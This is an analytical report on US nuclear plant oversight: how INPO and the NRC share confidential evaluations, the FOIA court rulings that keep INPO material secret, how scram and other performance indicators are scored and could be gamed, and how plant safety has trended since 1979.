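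The notice of violation carried no fine, but Entergy had to pay for the laboratory work, an investigation of the causes, new maintenance procedures and the extra inspection, which the NRC bills by the hour. The published documents do not give the total cost. The reactor spent less than six months in column 2.

The public may see fewer of these disputes in future. Under the May 2026 guidance, the NRC can call a licensee before issuing a preliminary decision and offer to go straight to the final one. A licensee that accepts would avoid a public conference, and outsiders would lose the chance to see how well the evidence withstood challenge.

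### What inspectors have little basis to cite

A plant can obey every NRC rule and still be mediocre. When the NRC revised its Enforcement Policy in February 2026, it restated its position that complying with its regulations "presumptively" gives the public adequate protection. An inspector who sees a maintenance department that is slow but follows the rules has no deficiency to record. The Action Matrix therefore shows little about how the 90 reactors in its top column differ, while INPO's grades separate plants much more finely.

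The NRC also has trouble acting on weak management before something breaks. Its follow-up report on Waterford, also called *Waterford Steam Electric Station, Unit 3* (2026), describes warnings that went back a decade. After replacing the same generator's governor in 2014, engineers wrote on the work order that the instructions should specify how tight to make the fastenings and call for a compound to stop them loosening. Nobody added this to the standard instructions, which the plant used again in January 2024. Entergy's investigation found that the company had missed several chances to fix its planning department, that earlier improvement plans had not lasted, and that staff had grown complacent.

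The NRC does look for such weaknesses. It inspects corrective action programmes, and when it records a finding it notes whether poor habits contributed. But it can usually demand a remedy only once those habits have produced a deficiency, and even then it may miss the deficiency. According to the NRC, Waterford's instructions had been in violation since June 2016, more than eight years before the generator failed.

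INPO's evaluators look for problems like neglected advice from engineers and a complacent planning department. They may have warned Entergy about both, but the public has no way to find out because INPO's evaluations are confidential.

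## What passes between INPO and the NRC, and what is kept from the public?

If INPO did warn Entergy about the habits behind the Waterford failure, the NRC's inspectors at the plant could have known. They can read INPO's evaluation reports on site but can't take them away. The NRC also receives INPO's event reports and some of its data. An agreement between the two bodies and the NRC's instructions to its inspectors keep nearly all of this from the public, and the courts have upheld the secrecy of what the NRC holds.

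### The agreement between the two

In 1981, INPO and the NRC signed an early agreement on sharing operating data. Dircks (1981) reported it to the commissioners that June in *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship*. INPO and the NRC have revised and widened the agreement several times since, and the current version dates from 1 December 2022. The NRC named that version as the governing text in its notice for an August 2026 meeting with INPO.

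An earlier version, the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), sets out the terms in detail. A 2010 revision changed only the name of one INPO product, according to Andersen (2010), *Updated Memorandum of Agreement*. Much of the 2007 text seems to have survived into the current agreement. The NRC's summary of a meeting with INPO on training (Miller, 2023) lists the ways the NRC checks the industry's training under the 2022 agreement, and they are nearly identical to those of 2007. The summary does not cover access to evaluation reports, so those terms may have changed more.

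The memorandum is not a contract. The NRC can depart from it whenever its legal duties require, though it should normally warn INPO first. The table shows what the 2007 terms gave the NRC and how much of that the public could see.

| Material | What the NRC gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Plant evaluation reports | Inspectors and managers may read them at the plant; managers may also read final reports at INPO's offices in Atlanta | Nothing |
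| INPO event reports | Copies, which staff can read on the NRC's internal network | Nothing, though the plant's own account of the event is often public |
| Performance indicators for each plant | Data on request, under a promise of confidentiality | Radiation doses for each plant, and results for the industry as a whole |
| Monthly operating data, such as hours of operation and reasons for shutdowns | Figures every quarter, for unrestricted use | Whatever the NRC publishes |
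| Coordination meetings | Briefings and discussion | Brief minutes |

The NRC can give INPO less in return, because it generally cannot share information that it withholds from the public. It tells INPO its inspection schedule twice a year, so that two large teams don't visit a plant at the same time. Each body can also send people to observe the other's work if the plant's owner agrees. The NRC expected to observe several INPO evaluations a year, but it would not normally send regional staff to one in their own region, presumably so that they didn't pick up leads on plants they inspect. When the NRC investigates a serious incident, INPO recommends people from the industry to join the team.

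INPO and the NRC may exchange facts at coordination meetings, but the NRC may not use the meetings to get INPO's advice on regulation. This restriction is meant to keep INPO outside a federal law on advisory committees, which imposes rules on groups that agencies consult for advice, including a general duty to meet in public. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, agreed in 1991 that the law did not cover INPO.

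Even so, the public sees only part of what INPO and the NRC discuss. Their annual executive meeting in August 2026 was scheduled for 9 a.m. to 4 p.m., according to the NRC's notice. The public could attend for one hour. A closed session followed so that the executives could discuss INPO's confidential information.

### What an inspector may do with an INPO report

Until August 1990, the NRC largely let its resident inspectors decide whether to review INPO's evaluations. In April 1990, a House subcommittee complained that the agency had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire to run at full power without reviewing certain INPO reports related to safety there. The NRC answered that it did not need to review every INPO document, because licensees already had to report significant violations and safety deficiencies. It also said its evaluations of the plant and INPO's were generally compatible,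 a claim nobody without INPO's reports could check. But the commissioners then decided it would be prudent for NRC staff to read every evaluation report.

Under the new rules, as GAO described them in 1991, the senior resident inspector had to read each report promptly, check whether it broadly matched the NRC's own view of the plant, and report any major disagreements to a supervisor. The inspector also had to make sure the utility had told the NRC about any significant safety issue in the report, and write a note confirming the review. But inspectors could not take the report away, copy it for colleagues or use it as a basis for regulatory action. The NRC did not normally track whether the utility had fixed what INPO found.

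There was an exception if a report raised questions that could substantially affect safety in the short term. The inspector could then ask the utility what it was doing about them, provided the head of the NRC's regional office agreed. NRC staff could not give GAO an example of this. They said that INPO's findings were very general and that resident inspectors already knew about any significant problem. The inspectors may have known, but Nieh, the NRC's current chairman, considers INPO's reviews far more intrusive than the NRC's own, so it would be odd if they never found anything important that an inspector had missed.

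The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records that a federal agency holds. NRC staff told GAO that the memorandum could not by itself prevent disclosure, and that they would release INPO reports in the agency's possession if the law required it. The ban on taking copies probably keeps the reports that inspectors read at the plant from becoming NRC records that the public could request.

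By 2007 the NRC had agreed to press for INPO's findings to be corrected only if they involved significant safety problems and it had no other reasonable way to do its job. It had also agreed that if an INPO evaluation led a utility to discover a violation, the NRC would treat it as one the utility had found itself. The NRC is generally more lenient towards such violations, so utilities have less reason to fear what INPO might find. NRC staff continued to read the evaluation reports on site.

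### A weakness that no rule makes reportable

A licensee must report a reportable problem no matter who found it, which is the main safeguard against INPO's confidentiality hiding something dangerous. INPO's part of the NRC's *United States of America Tenth National Report* describes how this works. If INPO comes across a matter that may be reportable, it alerts the utility's managers so that they can evaluate it and report it themselves. If INPO learns that a utility has failed to comply with federal regulations and has not told the NRC, INPO accepts an obligation to make sure the NRC finds out.

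That should work well in a clear case. If an evaluator finds that a safety pump stood idle for longer than the plant's licence allows, the utility has to report it and the public can read the report. The utility judges first whether a problem is reportable, but hiding something INPO already knew about would be a considerable risk.

At a hypothetical plant, the staff who plan maintenance keep reusing old instructions and rarely read the comments engineers leave on completed jobs. No equipment has failed, and the evaluator cannot point to a broken rule. INPO records an area for improvement, and the utility promises to fix it. The resident inspector reads the report, agrees with it and writes a note confirming the review.

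The utility has no event to report, the inspector has no deficiency to cite, and the danger isn't immediate enough for the NRC to question the utility under its exception for urgent problems. The inspector could look more closely at maintenance instructions during the next baseline inspection. If that turned up a violation, the NRC could issue a finding based on its own evidence. This is probably the most useful result of reading INPO's report, but it depends on one person remembering the warning and on a small sample including the right instructions.

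Two years later, a part that a crew put together from those instructions comes loose and disables a generator. The utility reports the failure, the NRC investigates, and the public learns that the instructions were poor. The public does not learn that INPO had already pointed out the underlying weakness, or whether the utility did what it promised. Outsiders also can't ask why the NRC's inspector, who had read the same warning, did not do more, so confidentiality here protects the NRC as well as the utility from scrutiny.

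The duty to report covers violations and events, but INPO is particularly good at finding weaknesses that have not yet become either. The duty therefore applies least to the information that most distinguishes INPO's work from the NRC's.

One narrow way for such a report to come out is through a licence challenge before the NRC's judges, where all parties must disclose information relevant to the dispute. That could include an INPO report's findings, which INPO might also have to produce under a subpoena. But the duty applies only to issues already in dispute, so opponents would have to raise the right issue without seeing the report. NRC staff told GAO that they knew of no case in which opponents had contested a safety issue that an INPO report covered. INPO's members are also supposed to avoid bringing its documents into litigation.

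### The safety notices that the NRC did not send

The NRC and INPO both warn plants about problems that have occurred elsewhere. The NRC does this mainly through "information notices", which are public and don't require a reply. In 1988 it agreed to make reasonable efforts to check INPO's event reports before issuing a notice about a specific event. If INPO had already covered the matter adequately, NRC staff could decide that a notice would be a waste of effort.

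GAO found that NRC staff had dropped a planned notice about 12 times in two years when INPO was addressing the same problem. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so it dropped roughly one in 16 of those it might have sent. In February 1990, for instance, staff were drafting a notice about incorrect relief valve settings at three plants, which could make the valves leak or discharge too much and disable a safety system. They abandoned the draft after INPO sent out its own report. They also dropped their notice about the 1989 electrical fault at Brunswick, partly because INPO was conducting a broader study of similar faults.

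The plants received the warnings either way, and in these two cases they received them sooner from INPO. Much of the underlying information was public, because each licensee reports its own events to the NRC. But the public did not learn that the NRC's experts thought a fault at one plant might also exist at others. A resident near a plant with the same kind of relief valve would have had to find the earlier event reports and work out the connection alone.

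The NRC could have avoided the duplication without secrecy. It sometimes drops a notice because a reactor manufacturer has already warned its customers, but it publishes every manufacturer's report it receives. It could not publish INPO's reports because it had promised to keep them confidential.

GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even if INPO had sent out similar information. The report contains no official NRC response because the two members of Congress who requested the study had asked GAO not to seek formal comments. By 2007 the NRC could no longer withhold a notice solely because INPO had addressed the issue, but it could still consider INPO's coverage. Staff could therefore drop a notice of doubtful value because INPO had already covered the issue, which GAO had wanted to prevent.

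### Eight years of litigation over the event reports

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Ralph Nader's consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for copies of INPO's event reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused. Replying to a request the group made that January, the NRC also listed 18 pages of INPO evaluation reports that it was withholding in full, so it held at least some evaluation material at the time. But the lawsuit that followed concerned the event reports.

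The Act exempts confidential commercial information. In the 1980s, courts decided what was confidential using a test from *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974). An agency could withhold commercial information if releasing it would probably make such information harder for the government to obtain in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. INPO was a non-profit without obvious competitors, so the argument centred on whether the NRC would lose access to information.

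A federal district court in Washington ruled for the NRC in 1986. The following year, a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court sent the case back for a closer look at the effects of disclosure. The district court ruled for the NRC again in March 1990, finding that the agency would be less efficient and effective if it could not keep its promise of confidentiality to INPO. A second appeals panel reversed that ruling in 1991, reasoning in part that the NRC had the power to demand the reports if INPO stopped volunteering them.

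The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and decided for the NRC in August 1992, by seven votes to four. It kept the 1974 test for information the government requires people to hand over. It created an easier test for information they provide voluntarily, which is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO had given its event reports to the NRC voluntarily and did not release them to the public, so the NRC could keep them secret. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

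Critical Mass had warned that agencies and companies could exploit such a rule, because an agency that wanted to keep information from the public could ask companies for it instead of ordering them to submit it. The majority replied that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, objected in her dissent that courts would no longer check whether a supplier's habit of secrecy was reasonable.

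In 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court made it even easier to withhold commercial information. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps. The Court ruled that the figures could stay secret and rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. Ginsburg, by then a justice, joined a partial dissent that would have required some genuine harm.

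INPO's documents easily fit this definition, because its members may not distribute them outside their own organisations and the NRC promises its best efforts to protect them. Since the 2019 decision, it also matters much less whether INPO volunteers a document. Under the 1992 rule, an order to hand over evaluation reports would have subjected them to the stricter test. Now the NRC could probably demand copies and still keep them from the public. The risk of forced disclosure is therefore a weaker reason than it was for inspectors to leave the reports at the plant.

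A requester might still have one argument left, because since 2016 the Act has barred agencies from withholding an exempt record unless they reasonably foresee that its release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or another law forbids its release. Lower courts have disagreed since *Argus Leader* about how to apply this requirement to commercial information. The NRC might find it hard to explain how releasing a thirty-year-old report about a faulty valve would cause harm.

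### Would publicity destroy candour?

INPO argues that people would tell it less if the public could read its evaluations. Evaluators learn a lot by asking staff what worries them, but a maintenance worker who expects the answer to appear in a newspaper may keep quiet, and a manager may tell staff to be careful what they say. INPO officials also told GAO that a utility facing public criticism would become defensive and concentrate on meeting requirements instead of aiming for excellence. They thought publication would turn INPO into another regulator. Because evaluations mainly record where a plant falls short of excellence, publishing them could also make a good plant look bad.

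Critics can reply that the NRC has the power to demand documents, so the government need not lose information just because INPO dislikes publicity. Utilities also have strong financial reasons to cooperate with INPO whether or not it publishes. These are good arguments for releasing event reports, which mostly describe what has already happened. They are weaker arguments for releasing evaluations, because a legal order cannot make a worried employee speak frankly.

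The evidence for INPO's position comes largely from people who run the system or work with it. When GAO asked whether disclosure would inhibit INPO's findings, NRC staff pointed to INPO's own position and the March 1990 court ruling. The judge had accepted that disclosure would harm the NRC's work, but was ruling on event reports and did not measure how openly plant staff speak to evaluators. After the full D.C. Circuit adopted its custom test in 1992, the NRC no longer had to prove such harm to keep INPO's material secret.

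The NRC's public enforcement offers some indirect support. Entergy commissioned laboratory tests to contest the white finding at Waterford, and a utility seems very unlikely to do that over a remark in an INPO report. But the NRC's finding also brought a notice of violation and extra inspections, so the case doesn't show how much of Entergy's resistance was due to the publicity.

INPO's founders originally meant to let each utility publish its own evaluation. They may have been naive, since they had barely begun evaluating plants, but they did not think secrecy was essential to INPO.

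Plant staff also speak to INPO knowing that a poor evaluation can raise their utility's insurance premiums or, as at Peach Bottom, help force out its executives. If they are as frank with evaluators as INPO believes, they are frank even though their bosses could lose their jobs. Their frankness may depend less on complete secrecy than on trust that the report's readers understand the plant and want to improve it. That would be a reason to keep interview notes and individual comments private, but it doesn't obviously justify hiding a plant's overall grade for decades.

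No one appears to have tested how much less candid plant staff would be if INPO published its evaluations. Public Citizen's comparison of leaked INPO reports with the NRC's is evidence about what INPO noticed, but it didn't measure whether people said less after the leak. INPO could learn more by releasing old evaluations of plants that have since closed, such as Vermont Yankee, with individuals' comments removed. If staff at other plants then became noticeably more guarded with its evaluators, INPO would have much better evidence that publication reduces candour than it has offered so far.

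## What happens to a safety indicator when rewards and penalties hang on it?

INPO and the NRC both track plants through performance indicators, such as scrams per hour of operation. A number is harder to dispute than an inspector's opinion, and collecting it is much cheaper than carrying out an inspection. But plants report their own figures, and a poor figure can bring extra NRC inspectors or an awkward call from INPO to the chief executive.

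The rules for the NRC's indicators are in the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), known as NEI 99-02, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. But the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance* describes the guideline as a joint product. INPO helped develop the original version, and plants prepare their NRC data in INPO's software.

### INPO's indicators and the composite index

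INPO's indicators measure both safety and production. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2020) lists them as capability factor (how much of its possible output a plant can produce), scrams, output lost while running, fuel failures, the availability of standby safety systems, worker accidents, water chemistry and radiation doses.

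INPO and WANO also combine indicators into a single index. US plants' scores are confidential, but the Canadian utility Ontario Power Generation (OPG) published its own for 2023 in its *2024 Nuclear Benchmarking Report* (2024). The WANO index it uses has ten components and a maximum score of 100. A plant gets full marks on a component once it reaches a set level, and doing better doesn't raise its score.

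| Component | Full marks at | Pickering | Darlington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability factor | 92% or more | 80.34% | 90.46% |
| Forced loss rate (output lost to unplanned problems) | 1% or less | 2.29% | 5.03% |
| Automatic scrams per 7,000 hours | 0.5 or less | 0.247 | 0.430 |
| Time backup feedwater was unavailable | 2% or less | 0.19% | 0% |
| Time emergency power was unavailable | 2.5% or less | 0% | 0% |
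| Time high-pressure cooling was unavailable | 2% or less | 0% | 0.02% |
| Fuel leakage (microcuries per gram) | 0.0005 or less | 0.000239 | 0.000106 |
| Radiation dose (person-rem per reactor) | 80 or less | 67.33 | 20.61 |
| Worker accidents per 200,000 hours | 0.2 or less | 0 | 0 |
| Water chemistry | 1.01 or less | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| **Index** | **100** | **82.78** | **89.44** |

Both plants got full marks for all seven components that OPG classes as safety. Darlington also got full marks for chemistry, so the 10.56 points it lost all came from capability factor and forced loss rate. OPG says these two carry the most weight. If ten weights add up to 100, the two largest must total at least 20.

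Electricity output is a reasonable clue to safety, because a plant that breaks down often is probably not well maintained. But the gap between Pickering's and Darlington's scores reflects output and water chemistry, and the seven safety components don't show that the higher-scoring plant is safer.

### The NRC's indicators and their thresholds

The NRC has 17 indicators and publishes all but the one for security. The thresholds below are from the 2013 guideline, which sets no yellow or red level for some indicators.

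| Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours | Over 3.0 | Over 6.0 | Over 25.0 |
| Unplanned power changes per 7,000 hours | Over 6.0 | None | None |
| Scrams with complications, in a year | Over 1 | None | None |
| Failures of a safety system's function, in a year | Over 5 or 6, by reactor type | None | None |
| Risk index for each of five safety systems | Over 1 in 1,000,000 | Over 1 in 100,000 | Over 1 in 10,000 |
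| Radioactivity in the coolant, as a share of the plant's limit | Over 50% | Over 100% | None |
| Coolant leakage, as a share of the plant's limit | Over 50% | Over 100% | None |
| Performance in emergency drills | Under 90% | Under 70% | None |
| Key emergency staff who took part in drills | Under 80% | Under 60% | None |
| Reliability of warning sirens | Under 94% | Under 90% | None |
| Lapses in controlling workers' exposure, in a year | Over 2 | Over 5 | None |
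| Lapses in controlling radioactive releases, in a year | Over 1 | Over 3 | None |
| Security equipment index | Over 0.080 | None | None |

The NRC has since replaced the siren indicator with one for the readiness of emergency facilities and equipment.

### What one scram is worth

The scram indicator covers the last four quarters:

scrams × 7,000 ÷ hours critical

A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, which in practice means when it is running. The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at about 80 per cent availability. Many reactors run for more of the year than that, so the table uses 8,000 hours.

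| Scrams in four quarters | Value | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | Green |
| 4 | 3.5 | White |
| 6 | 5.3 | White |
| 7 | 6.1 | Yellow |
| 29 | 25.4 | Red |

Each scram adds 0.875 to the indicator, but the first three do not change its colour. The fourth does, and it moves the reactor into the second column of the NRC's Action Matrix, which brings an extra inspection. Avoiding one scram therefore has no effect on the colour at most plants, but at a plant that has already had three, it prevents both the colour change and the inspection.

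The indicator also depends on how long the reactor has run. Three scrams in 6,500 hours give a value of 3.2, which is white. If a reactor has run for less than 2,400 hours, the NRC displays no value, because a single scram could turn the indicator white. This is fair to a plant that has been shut for a long refuelling, but a reactor shut for most of the year by serious problems also gets no scram colour.

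Suppose a reactor has had three scrams in the past year and a pump that feeds it water begins to fail. If the operators scram the reactor by hand, the indicator turns white. They could wait and hope the pump recovers, but if the reactor then shuts down automatically, the indicator turns white anyway, and they have spent longer in a worsening situation.

Operators might also lower the power gradually. A manual scram at 35 per cent power or less does not count if it completes a planned shutdown under normal procedures. The power reduction would probably count as an unplanned power change, but that indicator allows a plant about twice as many events before it turns white. A gradual shutdown may be the right choice if the fault is developing slowly, but it is dangerous if operators choose it to avoid a scram that counts.

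The indicator is only one reason to hesitate before scramming a reactor. Recovering from a scram is expensive, so a company would want to avoid one even if the NRC stopped counting scrams.

The WANO index creates a different incentive because it counts only automatic scrams. If an operator expects one and shuts the reactor down by hand first, the index doesn't count the shutdown. This rewards early action, and acting too early is usually safer than acting too late, but a plant could improve its score without having fewer shutdowns. The index also allows fewer scrams than the NRC does. Over two years of 8,000 hours each, a plant with one automatic scram has a rate of 0.44 per 7,000 hours and loses no points, while a plant with two has a rate of 0.88 and loses some.

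### Arguments over what counts

Almost as soon as the NRC began using the indicators, some industry representatives argued that counting manual scrams could discourage an operator from shutting down when that was the prudent choice. The NRC agreed to test a replacement, which it described in *RIS 00-021* (2000). It would count unplanned shutdowns, manual or automatic, that took the reactor from critical to shut down within 15 minutes.

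The NRC (2002) rejected the replacement indicator after a six-month trial at 13 plants. The old and new indicators counted the same eight scrams in the trial, but when NRC staff reviewed all 92 scrams the industry reported in 2000, they found 13 that the replacement would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have captured six of these, but the working group could not find one for the other seven. The NRC also concluded that the replacement did nothing to stop operators from avoiding a scram to escape a "hit" on the indicator, and might make the problem worse. It did not explain how, but a 15-minute limit would presumably have given operators a reason to take slightly longer.

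The NRC cited no case of an operator who had hesitated, so this episode is evidence of a plausible fear rather than of gaming. The companies that raised the concern also stood to gain from a count that left out one scram in seven. Still, the guideline now exempts shutdowns made to reduce the impact of an approaching tornado or a range fire that threatens power lines, so these precautions don't count against a plant.

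Plants also reported scrams in which the reactor lost its normal means of removing heat, and the same trial showed that they had undercounted these. Plants reported two such events in the trial, which used a revised definition, but none in the data they had submitted under the existing guidance. The NRC decided that the earlier data should have included both. It blamed the guidance's wording and adopted the revised definition.

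The NRC later dropped that indicator and now counts scrams with complications. A reactor that has more than one of these in four quarters is rated white, so after the first, the reactor's rating depends on whether a second scram counts as complicated. Plants and the NRC take disputes over this to a joint working group. The group decided in 2010 that a scram at Wolf Creek in Kansas was complicated, and in 2011 that one at the Robinson plant in South Carolina was not.

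*Archived FAQs* (2007), the NRC's collection of settled questions about all the indicators, ran to 170 pages by December 2007. In one entry, the utility PSEG argued that a scram should not count because a control rod had dropped into the reactor and stopped the chain reaction before the operators acted. Read literally, the rule supported PSEG, since the indicator covers scrams that occur while the reactor is critical. But the operators still had to deal with an unexpected fault, which is what the indicator is meant to track.

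NRC staff wrote in February 2026 that scram data is "objective and generally not subject to interpretation". That is true of most scrams, and a sudden shutdown from full power is very hard to hide. The disputes are over unusual cases, which a plant one scram short of a white rating has good reason to contest. Utilities have openly challenged how scrams are classified, but the record has no evidence that they concealed any.

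### Does confidentiality keep a number honest?

Plant managers may have reason to game INPO's numbers even though bad ones don't make headlines. The people who see INPO's results, including the insurer that sets a plant's premiums and the heads of other utilities, have more influence over a plant manager than the public does. INPO's Jeff Place told Gallier that a company's head office can also use INPO's online platform to compare its plants' indicators with the rest of the industry's.

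The evidence on executive pay is less direct. OPG sets top-down performance targets using comparisons with other plants. Companies often pay managers for meeting such targets, but this does not establish that anyone's bonus depends on a particular indicator.

Managers can also exploit the definitions behind the confidential figures. Under the forced loss rate, one of the two most heavily weighted components of the WANO index, a shutdown counts as planned if the plant schedules it at least four weeks ahead. A manager who discovers a worn part can repair it now and record a forced loss, or keep running it for a month and call the repair planned. Waiting could save some index points but not all, because the lost output would lower the capability factor either way. During that month, the plant would run with a part that its own staff wanted to replace.

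The accident rate in OPG's 2024 report left out contractors, so a plant could have improved its figure by giving contractors the most hazardous jobs. OPG's *2025 Nuclear Benchmarking Report* (2025) uses a "total" accident rate instead, which presumably includes them. INPO also has a total rate. If the new rate does include contractors, an industry body fixed a weak indicator without any public pressure.

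OPG's maintenance backlog shows how hard it can be to interpret even an honest improvement. In 2023 Darlington cut its backlog of minor equipment defects by 52 per cent and Pickering cut its own by 26 per cent, on a measure that comes from an INPO working group and relies on self-reported data. OPG attributes the cuts partly to faster repairs and frequent reviews of how staff had coded the outstanding jobs. Correcting wrong codes is good practice, but it can also shrink a backlog without any repairs. OPG does not separate the effect of recoding from that of faster repairs.

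These examples show that plants had opportunities for gaming, but none proves that a plant took one. Confidentiality makes gaming much harder to prove. Outsiders know about the disputes over Wolf Creek and PSEG because the NRC archives them, whereas INPO could have settled many similar disputes without the public hearing of any. INPO is well placed to catch a plant that manipulates its figures, since its evaluators have run plants and can compare the monthly data with what they see on site. That gives its members good reason to trust the numbers, but the public has little evidence that they are accurate.

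The numbers may also not need to be secret. In December 2025, OPG attached its 2024 benchmarking report to an application to the Ontario Energy Board, its rate regulator. The report gives OPG's own scores and the levels that divide the best plants from the rest, but not the other plants' individual results. An index score also contains no interview comments that might need protecting.

### Green almost everywhere

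The NRC used plants' performance in 1997 and 1998 to set the boundary between green and white at a level where about 95 per cent of plants would be green at any time. Performance then improved. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, every NRC indicator at every plant was green in the last quarter of 2019, as was every inspection finding that had a colour.

INPO has the same difficulty with some of its measures. The share of reactors meeting its goals for the availability of safety systems stayed between 93 and 98 per cent from 2004 to 2018. By 2000, the median plant had already gone three years without an automatic scram. But INPO can also rely on its grades, and the NRC has no equivalent.

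The NRC could reply that it designed the indicators to warn of trouble, not to rank good plants. It never meant them to cover every aspect of a plant's operation. On that view, a row of greens is a success. But a plant can deteriorate a long way before the warning comes. A reactor that runs 8,000 hours a year, with no scrams one year and three the next, is green in both years.

Lowering the threshold would restore some of the contrast, but luck would play a larger part. US reactors now average roughly one scram every two years. If 95 identical reactors each had that average, eight or nine would have two or more scrams in a given year by chance. A threshold of 1.0 would turn all of those white, although they were no worse than the others. It would also put many more operators one scram away from a penalty, where they have most reason to hesitate. Scrams have become too rare to distinguish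 one good plant from another, and a better set of indicators would need to measure something that happens more often.

### The revision that the NRC dropped

In 2025 NRC staff began to design such a set. They planned to revise all the indicators to cover more of each safety area, and then to cut the inspections that the new indicators made unnecessary. They gave up the full revision soon after starting, following meetings with the industry. Industry representatives had told them that the agency could target inspections with plant data it already had access to, without creating new indicators. The staff decided that the revision would not bring the benefits they had expected and turned to the inspections themselves. They planned to review indicators individually from January 2026.

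The industry's argument had some merit, because plants already report a great deal and have less reason to manipulate data that doesn't carry a colour rating. But access to data is a poor substitute for a published indicator. The public can see an indicator, and its threshold commits the NRC in advance to a response. Staff who consult plant data privately can overlook a bad figure without having to explain why.

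Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, had hoped the review would produce an approach to oversight that suited both existing reactors and the new designs expected over the next decade. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* (2026), he called the staff's decision to abandon that approach "a missed opportunity", but he approved most of the inspection changes.

Staff had justified those changes partly with the old indicators, citing the long fall in scrams to support the cut in inspection hours. Good industry-wide figures therefore now help every plant get a lighter inspection programme. One plant's scrams hardly affect the national total, so this probably adds little pressure on an individual operator, but it gives the industry as a whole an interest in how the NRC counts scrams.

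The NRC's assessments of its own work do not fill the gap. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that the agency met its goals on 12 of 17 measures and attributed four of the five misses to that year's government shutdown. The misses involved problems such as unfinished inspections, late reports and thinly staffed resident offices. Such measures do not test whether plants' figures are accurate or whether the indicators are still informative. The commissioners had also let staff suspend their annual self-assessment report for 2024 and 2025.

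Crowell asked staff to explain by the end of 2026 how they would tell whether the cuts had harmed oversight and which indicators they would use. If they choose the existing ones, scrams across the country could double without moving any reactor's indicator to white, as long as no reactor had more than three in 8,000 hours.

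## Did plants get safer, and was INPO a cause?

US nuclear plants have become much safer since 1979 by nearly every published measure. INPO probably contributed, but it began work just as the NRC tightened its own oversight, and no published study appears to have separated their effects.

### The trends

The Nuclear Energy Institute collected the table's figures for 1980 to 2018. NRC staff made the other comparisons, which begin in 2000, for their February 2026 paper on inspections.

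| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams at the median reactor | 7.3 in 1980 | 0 in 2000 |
| Median capability factor | 62.7% in 1980 | 91.1% in 2000 |
| Scrams nationwide, manual and automatic | 285 in 1988 | 92 in 2000; 44 in 2018 |
| Average scrams per year | 2000–2004 | About half as many since 2020 |
| Accident precursors per year | 2000 | About 60% fewer by 2024 |
| Findings above green per year | 2000–2014 | About 70% fewer since 2015 |
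| Performance indicators above green per year | 2000–2014 | 86% fewer in 2015–2024 |

Most of the fall in scrams came in INPO's first two decades. An NRC fact sheet, which probably uses a slightly different count, reports about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985 and a nearly tenfold drop by 2007. Over the same period, plants also came to need their safety systems only about a tenth as often. Progress has been slower since 2000, and scrams rose slightly towards 2024.

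The fall in precursors is probably the best evidence of recent improvement, because the NRC's analysts decide what counts as a precursor and their criteria have changed little since 2000. The fall in findings above green is harder to interpret. The NRC revised its thresholds for security findings during the period, which accounts for some of the drop. Its staff attribute much of the rest to plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous. That made plants safer, but it doesn't mean that equipment failed less often.

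Green findings offer a rough check on this. NRC staff separate problems that inspectors discovered from those that became apparent by affecting the plant's equipment or operation. The number of problems discovered by inspectors rose and fell with changes in guidance and with the pandemic, while the number in the other group fell by 25 to 50 per cent over about 20 years. That is a smaller improvement than the headline figures suggest, but still a substantial one.

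The Union of Concerned Scientists, a regular critic of the industry, also found improvement. Its report *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* (2015) counted nine "near misses" in 2014, down from ten in 2013 and 14 in 2012. It defined these as safety or security incidents that prompted an investigation. Three years is a short period, and the count depends partly on which incidents the NRC chooses to investigate.

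### The record of no accidents

Camacho writes that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since utilities created INPO. That is true if "accident" means serious damage to the core of a commercial power reactor. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such accidents were already rare.

A reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year. Published figures allow a rough count of reactor-years before and after the 1979 accident. *Learning by accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) lists the opening years of 47 large plants that started up before 1976. Together, those plants had been in service for about 280 reactor-years by March 1979. This is a minimum, because it leaves out small plants and those that opened later, including the reactor that melted.

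The fleet has accumulated about 4,500 reactor-years since the start of 1980, assuming it grew steadily through the 1980s, stayed near 104 reactors in the 1990s and then shrank slowly. NRC staff count 13 closures and four restarts or new reactors from 2000 onwards, so with 95 reactors now, there must have been about 104 in 2000. The fleet grew by 66 per cent in the decade after the accident, which implies that it started that decade with about 63.

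Statisticians have a quick rule for a record with no accidents in it. The highest accident rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, is about three divided by the number of reactor-years:

3 ÷ 4,500 = 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year

If the rate of core damage were higher than 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year, the chance of having had no accident would be below 5 per cent. For 95 reactors, a rate of 1 in 1,500 would mean a damaged core about every 16 years. The true rate is probably much lower, but the accident-free record is not enough to establish that.

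The record is also only moderate evidence that accidents became less likely. At the earlier rate of one accident in 280 reactor-years, there would have been about 16 more by now. But this comparison is biased against the earlier period. Utilities founded INPO in response to an accident, so the years before INPO were bound to contain one.

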